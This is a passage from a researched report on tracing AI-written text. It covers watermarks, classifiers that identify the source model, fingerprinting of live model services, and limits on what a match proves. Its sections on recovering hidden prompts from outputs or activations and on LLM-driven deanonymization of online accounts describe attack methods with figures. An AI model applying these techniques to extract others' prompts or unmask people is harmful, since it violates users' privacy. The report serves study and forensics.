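They also trained a classifier to recognise one chosen entity. It identified all 100 of that entity's texts but also wrongly flagged 48 of 1,500 texts by the other 15 entities, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if the chosen account had written one of 10,000 anonymous posts, the classifier would be expected to wrongly flag about 320 of the others.

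Few people have published 4,000 labelled AI texts under one name, and the account's key would have to stay the same across all of them. The outsider test on text covered only one setting of one method, in which each green list depended on a single preceding token. Aremu and colleagues did not test whether the classifier still works after paraphrasing, or whether combining several anonymous posts by the same author would help. They suspect watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities would be harder for an outsider to learn, but they haven't tested this.

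### Whether providers use account-level marks

No major provider is publicly known to put account-level watermarks in its text. The published version of Google's SynthID-Text is zero-bit, meaning that it shows only whether text carries the watermark, but a provider that already uses it could mark each account's text with a different key.

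## Recognising a model by its unmarked writing

A text without a watermark may still show which model wrote it, because models differ in wording and layout. The clinic's lawyer wants to use these differences to identify the model behind a finished post. A company that pays for access to a model wants to use them to check that a live service runs the model it advertises. The company's task is easier because it can choose its questions and repeat them as often as it likes.

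### Learning a model's habits

Researchers usually identify the model behind a text by training a classifier on labelled examples. They send the same prompts to every candidate model and measure features of the answers, such as how often each word appears or the number of headings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "overall" appears in 30% of model A's answers and 10% of model B's. If the two models were equally likely at the start, finding the word makes A three times as likely as B. A heading that appears in 40% of A's answers and 20% of B's doubles the odds to six to one, as long as the two clues are independent. Real clues overlap, since answers with headings often have lists as well, so the classifier has to learn how much weight each clue deserves. In logistic regression, a common method, the score of model k is

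sₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the value of feature j, wₖⱼ is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and bₖ is a starting value. The model with the highest score wins.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each chatbot and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression on single words and word pairs identified the right chatbot 85.5% of the time, and a neural network did so 97.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

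To find out what the network was relying on, they stripped or scrambled the answers and trained it again on the result.

| What the network saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the evidence is therefore in the choice of words. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Even very common words helped to tell the models apart, because Claude used "the" and "and" less than the others did.

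The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer on a forum will probably delete an opening like "Certainly!", so the lawyer may never see this clue. Modarres and colleagues' classifier chose the right one of eight models 81% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 76% when they cut up to 15 words from each end of the answers. They had only about 640 training answers per model, which may be one reason their results are lower than Sun and colleagues'.

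Longer texts are easier to attribute to a model, but in Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy levelled off at around 256 tokens, so the clinic post, at about 400, is long enough. Asking for a particular style didn't hide the source. Four small open models could still be told apart 93.0% of the time when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% of the time when it asked for plain text.

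### What editing does to the evidence

Classifiers can often identify a model even after its text has been paraphrased. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword chatbots' answers, a classifier still identified the original chatbot 91.4% of the time. Accuracy was 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising, so part of what identifies a model must be the content of its answers. But the researchers trained a new classifier for each kind of rewriting, on texts reworded by the same program, whereas the lawyer wouldn't know whether anyone had reworded the post, or with what program.

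Modarres and colleagues found a larger effect. Full paraphrasing cut accuracy from 81% to 72%. When they also trimmed both ends and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, it fell to 56%. They then tested how much of this altered text the classifier needed, using answers of at least 400 words. It was right about 50% of the time with the whole answer, 27% with 50 words from the end and 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

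The user's task affects accuracy more than any of these factors. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on a new set of prompts, it identified the right model for 95% of answers that gave advice or made an argument, and for 88% of stories. It managed only 36% for rewritten passages and 39% for texts that combined supplied notes. In both tasks the user supplies most of the content, which leaves the model fewer choices. Accuracy also varied widely between models. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30 of its 40 rewritten passages, but GPT-4.1 in only five.

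The lawyer has a reasonable chance of identifying the model with a classifier if the clinic's accuser typed one line and had the chatbot invent the rest. But if a patient wrote the complaint and the chatbot tidied it up, the result is probably wrong.

*Beyond Via* (2026) studied a similar mixture, scientific abstracts that models had polished. A classifier could tell two models' versions apart about 80–90% of the time, but its accuracy fell to about 60% with four models. When the choices included human authors, the classifier also fairly often mistook human abstracts for a model's work.

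A classifier trained on one language can also do worse on another. Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right 84% of the time on Chinese answers when they trained it on Chinese, but only 39% of the time when they trained it on English and left out features tied to particular words. Anyone investigating a Chinese post would need Chinese samples from every candidate model.

### Sister models and copies

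The models that Desai and colleagues tested almost never identified the right version. A classifier does better when it only has to choose between two given versions. The next table gives Modarres and colleagues' results for pairs of related models, based on single unedited answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Two sizes | 61% |
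| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 update | Two releases | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Two sizes | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Two sizes | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | Two product lines | 83% |
| Two releases of Mistral Small | Two releases | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Original and distilled copy | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and 2B | Original and distilled copy | 78% |
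| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Original and distilled copy | 99.6% |

Identifying which model wrote a text is harder when there are more than two candidates. Sun and colleagues picked the right model from four sizes of Qwen 2.5 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another. The table shows that, despite this training, the copy and the original are often easier to tell apart than two ordinary members of a family. In the Mistral case, much of the difference was superficial, since accuracy fell from 99.6% to 88% after paraphrasing.

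Training on another model's outputs passes on some of that model's habits. Sun and colleagues trained two open models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

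A text that resembles ChatGPT's writing may therefore come from another model trained on ChatGPT's answers, with or without OpenAI's permission. If the lawyer's classifier attributes the post to ChatGPT, OpenAI may search its logs and find nothing because another model wrote it.

### Putting questions to a live service

A live service offers much better evidence than a single text, but asking it "What model are you?" is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open models that answered wrongly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind.

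Pasquini and colleagues developed LLMmap, an early method for identifying a model from its answers to chosen questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its settings or hidden instructions. For example, asking about the size of the training data works well because the answer, though often made up, differs between versions. Given the answers to eight questions, a trained classifier picked the correct model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. LLMmap was designed for security testing, since an attacker who knows which version an application uses can prepare an attack for that version.

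A customer who already has a trusted copy of the advertised model can ask a simpler question, which is whether the two behave in the same way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical test. The customer sends the same prompts to both, about ten times each, and calculates

distance = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2·A(reference, service)

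where A is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If the service runs the same model, its answers should agree with the reference answers about as often as the reference answers agree with each other, and the distance should be near zero. To see how large a distance chance alone produces, the customer can shuffle the two sets of answers together, split them at random and calculate it again many times.

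In simulations with a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected the typical change in 77% of trials. The changes included quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and a green-list watermark. An outsider who had an unmarked copy of the model but not the watermark's key could therefore find out that a provider was using such a watermark.

Other researchers have had less success. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same test usually detected quantisation in small models only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-positive rate. Two genuine copies of a model could also look quite different if they ran on different software. Parikh cites a study, *AgentProv*, in which the test wrongly rejected 67% of genuine models when they were given a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions placed before the user's message.

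### Comparing answers to trivial questions

Asking for a single word makes the comparison cheaper, because the same few answers keep coming up. Suppose a trusted copy of a model, asked ten times for a random number between 1 and 100, answers 47 eight times and 42 twice. The service under test answers 42 eight times and 47 twice. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart these two distributions are. It is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

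JSD = H(average distribution) − ½·[H(reference) + H(service)]

Here the average distribution is an even split between 42 and 47, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each original distribution is an 80/20 split, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The divergence is therefore 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. It can range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the trusted copy answered another ten times, giving 47 seven times and 42 three times, the divergence between its two batches would be only about 0.01.

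Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected such answers from 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The ten tasks included naming a random number, a colour and an animal, and calling a coin toss. Each task was given in four languages, for a total of 40 prompts, and most models answered each prompt 30 times. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53.

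Across the individual prompts, the median divergence between two halves of one model's answers was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between the answers of two different models. Bruckner also assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was correct 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, which is not accurate enough to establish where a model came from.

The method is better at checking a claimed identity. The tester averages the divergence over all the prompts and accepts the claim if the average is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine services but accepts fewer impostors. When the threshold was set to make these two error rates equal, both were 7.3%. With only eight prompts, or about 120 one-word answers, both were 10.6%.

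A 7.3% error rate is good enough for choosing which services to inspect, but not for accusing one. If ten of 1,000 services were fakes, the test would catch about nine and also flag about 72 genuine ones. The number of false alarms could be higher, because Bruckner's genuine cases compared two halves of the same collection of answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than an impostor pair fell from 97% to 88%.

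### One-word answers and lists of integers

Two papers from late 2026 identify the exact model rather than its family. Parikh asks everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and compares the answers with records from 94 models, most of which had answered each question eight times. Each candidate model gets a score for every answer, and the scores add up:

score = log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1·V)]

where n is how often the model has given that answer before, N is how often it has answered the question, and V is the number of different answers on record from all the models, plus one. Suppose model A answered "petrichor" five times out of six and model B never did. If an unknown service now answers "petrichor", that one word favours A over B by 5.1 to 0.1, or 51 to 1. The added 0.1 means that an answer a model has never given before counts heavily against it but doesn't rule it out.

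One answer to each of forty questions was enough to identify the model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. On nearly the same task, picking the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence was right only 65% of the time, because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution well.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, use a single request to ask a model for 294 integers between 1 and 355, chosen by "first instinct" and without tools. A trained classifier then identifies the model from how often each number occurs and how the numbers follow one another. Among 51 models, it was correct 92.7% of the time with one list and 96% with two. With only the first 32 integers, accuracy was 50%. In two-thirds of the mistakes on single lists, the classifier confused models from the same family.

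The two accuracy figures are almost equal, but they come from different sets of models, so we can't use them to rank the methods. Meng and colleagues' test takes one request, compared with forty for Parikh's. Parikh's is easier to check because anyone can read the answers behind a decision. It is also easier to extend, because adding a model only requires sampling it, whereas Meng and colleagues would have to retrain their classifier.

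Parikh also tested the method under more realistic conditions. It identified all ten models that a second provider, DeepInfra, served under code names. With 31 questions asked twice each, it was right 98% of the time for models without a system prompt, 89% when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% when the prompt gave the model a name and a friendly manner. Meng and colleagues did not control for system prompts, so it is unknown how much these affect their method's accuracy.

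Providers could try to cheat on either test. Parikh suggests that a dishonest provider could recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model, and that keeping the questions secret and changing them might prevent this. A request for 294 random integers would be even easier to recognise.

### Services that supply a different model

Audit results depend heavily on which services the auditors test. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven behaved differently from the versions Meta had published. The companies may not have substituted other models, since quantisation or different sampling settings would also produce a difference. Some of the differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

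*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) looked at "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. Of 24 services, 11 failed an identity test and another three differed substantially from the official model. One that advertised GPT-4o mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen2.5-7B scores 3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 14% for the real GPT-4o mini. Two services that advertised GPT-5 resembled much older Chinese models.

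The results on OpenRouter were better. Parikh tested 96 services there in October 2026, covering 13 open models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. Of the other four, one was probably the right model with its reasoning mode turned off, and Parikh could not explain two.

The last was a clear substitution. The service advertised Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st among the 94 candidates. When Parikh asked for its name, it answered "Gemma 4" in two of three tries. Its billing also matched Gemma 4's token counts exactly. Models divide text into tokens differently, and for three test messages the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, while genuine Maverick services charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the case,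 OpenRouter no longer listed the service.

This case shows how other evidence can strengthen a finding based on a fingerprint. The one-word answers suggested where to look, and the billing records confirmed the result without relying on writing habits. For the two unexplained services, the extra checks did not agree, and Parikh left those cases open.

A test like this could help the clinic's lawyer only after other evidence had pointed to a particular app. If the app's operator wouldn't say which model it used, the lawyer could test the app to learn which developer to approach. But the test would identify only the model in use that day, and the operator might have changed models since the post appeared.

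### Silent changes of version

A customer can use the same tests to find out whether a provider has changed the model it offers under a given name. The customer must have saved answers from the same service at an earlier date to compare with the new ones.

The test detects large changes to a model more reliably than small ones. Gao and colleagues detected a swap between unrelated models every time, and a swap from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B in 76% of trials. They detected even light extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

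Small updates are easier to detect with more answers. Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell DeepSeek V4 Flash from its update 67% of the time from one answer. If errors were independent and equally common for both versions, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 96% of the time. But the classifier was trained on labelled answers from both versions. A customer who suspects a silent change has labelled samples only from the old version, and can conclude that the service has changed without knowing which model replaced it.

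A detected change may also come from the provider rather than the model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. Ten of these pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through Microsoft's Azure and through OpenAI. A customer whose requests moved from one provider to another could mistake the move for a model update.

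Models' habits seem stable enough for these tests to work over a few months. Parikh retested 14 models after intervals of a few weeks to three months, and their favourite answers were the same for 89% of the questions. When a single day's answers were split in half, the favourite answers in the two halves matched for 84% of the questions, though each half had fewer samples. Bruckner did not measure changes over several months.

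In one of Parikh's two unexplained cases, Mistral may have silently replaced a model with a newer release. Mistral's own service for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closer to those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603, in two of three runs. In the third run, they were closest to those of an older Mistral model. However, the service also adds a fixed block of 12 tokens to every message, which could have changed the answers. The two releases divide text into tokens in the same way, so the billing records couldn't show which one was running.

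### Models missing from the list

Most of these methods choose from a fixed list of candidates. If the real source isn't on the list, the classifier picks the closest listed model, often with no sign of the error. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

A list can also fall out of date within weeks because developers release models so often. A new model is easy to add while it is available, but an old one may be impossible to add because nobody can collect fresh samples after every provider has withdrawn it. Three models disappeared from OpenRouter before Parikh had finished sampling them. An investigation into a post from two years ago would depend on whether someone had saved suitable samples at the time.

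A better test can return "none of these". Pasquini and colleagues built a version of LLMmap that stores a signature for each model and can add new ones later. Bruckner's threshold can be used to reject a false claim about a particular model. A classifier for existing text could return no match when no candidate fits well, but Modarres and colleagues tested only texts from known models. They warn against using their method alone to make decisions about individuals.

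A model's ancestry can also be misleading. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found that the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's, probably because of heavy further training. Bruckner also found that answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to Qwen3 235B's as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Parikh found the same pairing with different questions. Writer has not said which model, if any, Palmyra X5 came from. The resemblance is strong evidence of a connection but doesn't prove one.

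### From model to user

A model fingerprint does not identify a user, and even a user's choice of settings barely changes it. When Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish answers that one Llama model had written under different sampling methods, they were right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A fingerprint comes closest to identifying a customer when a business has its own version of a model. Modarres and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models small amounts of extra training, as a business might do for its own product. They could tell the adapted models from the originals by word choice alone about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Hidden instructions can also leave traces that point to a particular application. Even a perfect match would lead the lawyer only to the business that runs the app.

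## What an output reveals about the person who asked for it

The wording of the clinic post depends on the model, what the user typed, any hidden instructions an app added, and perhaps the user's own prose. An outsider without a key or a log can look for traces of the last three, and for any account-level watermark they have learned to recognise.

### Working back to the prompt

"Language model inversion" means recovering a prompt from a model's output. The usual method is to send a model many known prompts and train a second model to predict each prompt from its output. This method can't be fully reliable, because different prompts can produce the same output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2".

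*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the first work on the problem, used probabilities rather than text. It took the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary at the point where its answer would begin. These probabilities contain a lot of information about earlier words. When the researchers replaced one word of a passage with a synonym, the probabilities of unlikely tokens were still slightly different many words later. The text shows only which token was chosen, and that gives at most 15 bits of information.

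The second model used the probabilities to recover 27% of prompts word for word, or 23% with the chat version of Llama 2. A model given only the text of one answer recovered no prompts exactly, though it got many individual words right.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) raised the share of prompts recovered from Llama 2 Chat to 51%. They used the probabilities at up to 64 successive tokens, since parts of a prompt may not affect the answer until later. They recovered 33% of prompts to the newer Llama 3. On conversational prompts unlike those in the training data, the rates fell to 13% for Llama 2 Chat and 5% for Llama 3.

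An outsider can sometimes work out these probabilities from a live service by repeating a request and adjusting the scores of individual tokens. This works only if the hidden prompt is present in every request, as an app's standing instructions would be. Nobody can do this for the clinic post, because its prompt was in someone else's chat.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, reveal even more. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, describe SipIt, an earlier method that can provably reconstruct the exact input from these activations. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) considers an attack by a cloud server that runs part of a model and receives the activations from the part the user runs. *PANOPTICON* (2026) tests a similar attack among participants who jointly run a model. In both cases, the threat is whoever operates the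 computers, not someone reading the finished text.

When only text is available, having many answers to the same prompt makes the prompt easier to recover. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) recovered 21% of prompts exactly, using 64 answers for each. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs as few as five answers and no specially trained model, but it is designed to recover a similar prompt rather than an exact copy.

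The lawyer has only one answer, and when Ye and colleagues tested Zhang's method on single answers, it recovered just 4% of prompts exactly. Showing GPT-4o four examples and asking it to guess the prompt worked about as well. GPT-4o also judged the guesses, and rated 65% of them close in meaning to the original. Ye and colleagues' method recovered 10% of prompts exactly and 74% in meaning, but it requires the model's weights, which developers of closed models don't release.

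Suhail and colleagues report better results at recovering a prompt from one answer, without the weights of the model that wrote it. They train a model to write backwards, from the end of the answer to its beginning and then into the prompt. In a test on 100 prompts of about 25–30 tokens, they report recovering 65% exactly for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

These "exact" rates may be the share of tokens in the right place, and are probably not the share of whole prompts recovered. The same table gives a word-overlap score, which should be 100% for every perfectly recovered prompt, so its average can't be lower than the share of prompts recovered perfectly. For Llama 2, that average is 12%, which is below the "exact" rate.

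The next table compares the methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, although the test prompts differed between some of the studies.

| Method | What it needs | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at up to 64 tokens | 51% |
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities at one token | 23% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text of 64 answers | 21% |
| Ye and colleagues | Text of one answer and the model's weights | 10% |
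| Zhang and colleagues, retested | Text of one answer | 4% |
| Suhail and colleagues | Text of one answer | 17%, possibly of tokens |

Even a good reconstruction of the prompt might not help the lawyer. The most likely prompt for the clinic post is something like "write a complaint about a dental clinic that reuses needles", which anyone could guess. If the user typed a name, it is already in the post if the model repeated it, and no method can recover it if it had no effect on the answer. A model trained to produce complete prompts may invent a name in that case.

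### Traces of an app's hidden instructions

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help the owner of an app's system prompt find out whether a rival has copied it.

They wrote three system prompts for each of eight sets of questions: an original, a reworded copy, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. Four commercial models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, answered 250 questions per set, three times under each prompt. The researchers tested every pairing of a model running the original with a model running the suspected copy, for a total of 288,000 responses. They turned the answers into embeddings and calculated, for each question,

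gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

A positive gap suggests a copy. Subtracting the second term matters because two answers to the same question are similar whatever the system prompt.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The average was 0.876 when the original and the suspect ran on the same model, and 0.725 when they ran on different models. Results also depended on the task. The choice of system prompt explained 43% of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems, which a model can work through in many styles, but under 2% of the variation in answers to a set of general-knowledge questions.

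Rewording the stolen prompt did little to hide it. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone hid it much better on one task with short answers, cutting the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547.

Chen and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over 25 questions would detect a copy more than 99.9% of the time, but this figure doesn't account for false positives. They expect an unrelated prompt's gaps to average about zero, so roughly half could be positive by chance, and a majority vote could wrongly flag the prompt about half the time. A usable test would need a stricter threshold.

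*PROMPRINT* (2026) searches for questions where the first token of the answer reveals whether a particular system prompt is in use. The chosen token had a probability of over 74% under that prompt and below 2.2% on average under others. Both methods require a live service that answers chosen questions, so they can't be used on a forum post.

An investigator of the romance scam is in a better position because the bot still replies. For *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained a model to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. A second chatbot steered the conversations through ordinary topics such as customer support. On system prompts absent from the training data, the model's AUC was 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 when the researchers combined 50 conversations per agent.

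The method was also tested on real services. It scored 0.93 on five airlines' chatbots, with the airlines' names removed, and 0.87 on suspected scam accounts that had contacted a simulated victim. People rather than chatbots may have run some of those accounts, so the second result doesn't isolate the effect of a system prompt. But it suggests that police could link messages sent to several victims to one operation before they know who runs it.

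Hidden instructions can include facts about a user. Some chatbots save details from earlier chats and add them to later prompts, so an answer could mention an illness or a child's name that the user never typed in the current chat. The experiments by Chen's and White's teams don't measure how often this happens, because their system prompts specify tasks and behavior rather than describe a user. *PANOPTICON* uses data containing personal details, but its attack reads internal activations, so it doesn't measure how often those details appear in the output either.

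### Personal style after AI rewriting

If a patient wrote the clinic post and a chatbot improved it, some of the patient's style may remain. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested this with blogs, work emails and news articles that people had written before modern chatbots existed. Malik and Awan trained two classifiers on each author's original writing. One counted short sequences of letters and words, and the other was LUAR, a neural network designed to recognise authors. A small Qwen model then rewrote other texts by the same authors to make them clearer and more professional.

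| Texts | Authors | LUAR, before and after | Letter and word counts, before and after | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% | 2% |
| Emails | 20 | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.1% | 5% |
| News | 25 | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% | 4% |

Malik and Awan emphasise the large drops for LUAR, but the simpler classifier matters more to someone who wants to stay anonymous, because an investigator can use whichever method works best. That classifier still identified the right blogger for 42.5% of rewritten posts, perhaps because the rewriting kept names and subjects. News articles stayed easy to attribute because each journalist had a regular subject.

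GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini Flash reduced LUAR's accuracy almost as much as Qwen did. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice didn't prevent most of the loss. Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect: it lowered the simpler classifier's accuracy on blogs by five percentage points. A patient who asks for a spelling check therefore keeps far more of their recognisable style than one who asks for a professional rewrite.

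Extra text helped less when a chatbot had rewritten it. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author from eight original posts, but its accuracy levelled off at about 50% with rewritten ones. Both classifiers were trained only on original writing, so an investigator might do better by first putting each suspect's known writing through the same chatbot. Classifiers that identify models also improved when researchers retrained them on paraphrased answers.

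These tests always included the true author among the candidates, and the training data contained an average of 119 posts per blogger. The clinic's lawyer may have no list of suspects, let alone samples of their writing.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse process, in which a model writes the draft and a person edits it. An OpenAI model drafted personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, from details that 81 participants supplied. The participants then edited their drafts until the writing sounded like them.

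Participants' edits moved the model's drafts closer to their own style, and more so than to other people's. But the edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the person's unassisted writing, and they resembled other participants' edited drafts more than the person's own unassisted texts. Participants often felt that the edited version represented them well, so their impression is a poor guide to how much of the model's style remains. The study measured similarity and did not test whether anyone could identify the editor, so it shows only that editing restores some personal style.

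### Matching anonymous accounts to people

Language models have become much better at identifying people from their own writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used them to compare what anonymous accounts had revealed over time with what was known about possible owners. The models could name a match or decline to answer. Precision is the share of named matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the people sought whom the models correctly identify.

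In the largest test, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. It found 54% of the accounts at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. A separate test of pool sizes gives only 33% at 99% precision for the same number of candidates, so the 45% figure is uncertain.

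A larger pool made the task only a little harder. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% for a million candidates, though they haven't tested a pool that large.

The amount a person has revealed matters more. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with their posts in more specialised ones, using only the opinions of films they expressed. With 9,781 candidates, the system found 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

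The Hacker News results probably overstate recall. The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they chose people who had publicly linked their two profiles, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. People who try to stay anonymous probably reveal less.

Everyone in the main tests also had a matching account in the pool, which isn't true of most real searches. At 54% recall and 90% precision, a search for 1,000 such people gives 540 correct matches and 60 wrong ones. Suppose instead that only 100 of the 1,000 had an account, and that the system still made wrong matches for 6% of the 1,000. It would then give 54 correct matches and 60 wrong ones, so slightly more than half of its matches would be wrong.

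Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. Their system named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those to be correct, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. The clues came from what the scientists said, so the result applies to what users tell a chatbot, not to text it writes for them to publish.

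These recall figures all come from human writing, so they don't apply to the clinic post if a chatbot wrote it. The post is also a single short text, while many of the Reddit profiles drew on hundreds of comments. Its most revealing clues are probably the Tuesday appointment and the hygienist's name, which would help the clinic identify the user more than they would help a stranger.

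## What a match proves and who can check it

Suppose Anthropic's detector finds a watermark in the clinic post. The lawyer could hold someone responsible only if every statement in this table were true.

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The post carries Claude's watermark | The match is a false positive |
| Claude produced the marked words | Someone forged the mark |
| Claude's text contained the accusation | Someone added the accusation afterwards |
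| The request came from a particular account | The mark has no account number, and the log may be gone |
| A particular person made the request | Several people share the account, or a thief took it over |
| That person meant to make the accusation | Claude invented it, or was translating someone else's complaint |
| That person published the post | Someone else found the text and posted it |

The detector helps establish only the first two statements. If each statement were 90% likely given the ones above it, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48%.

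*Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) compares a watermark to a car's registration. The registered keeper may not have been driving when an accident happened, but the record gives investigators a starting point. Claude's mark reveals less than a number plate, because it identifies only the equivalent of the car's make.

### How often a match is right

The share of matches that are right depends on how common the mark is among the texts someone checks, as well as on the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of matches are right.

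Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. These rates are roughly OpenAI's figures for 200-token passages on psychology.

| | 5% of essays are marked | 0.5% of essays are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays | 500 | 50 |
| Correct matches | 400 | 40 |
| Unmarked essays | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| False matches | 95 | About 100 |
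| Share of matches that are right | 81% | 29% |

In general, if m is the share of texts with the mark, d is the detection rate and a is the false-positive rate, then

share of matches that are right = d·m / (d·m + a·(1 − m))

The school doesn't know m, but the number of matches gives a clue. The detector flags 495 essays in the first case and about 140 in the second. If it flags little more than 1% of the essays, most of those matches are probably false.

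Running the same detector again on the same essay doesn't help, because the text and the key haven't changed. A stricter threshold reduces false matches. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, the second case would produce 40 correct matches and about ten false ones. In practice, the stricter detector would also miss more of the marked essays.

The lawyer has only one post, so other evidence has to take the place of m. A match makes the odds that the post is marked 80 times higher, where 80 is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. If the lawyer put the chance at 50% before the test, a match would raise it to about 99%. If the chance was one in 200, a match would raise it only to 29%. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, so a match on an American town's forum is more likely to be a false positive than the same match on an Irish one.

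### Translation and proofreading

Even a correct match shows only that a model processed the text. Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive", because people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise text that came from somewhere else.

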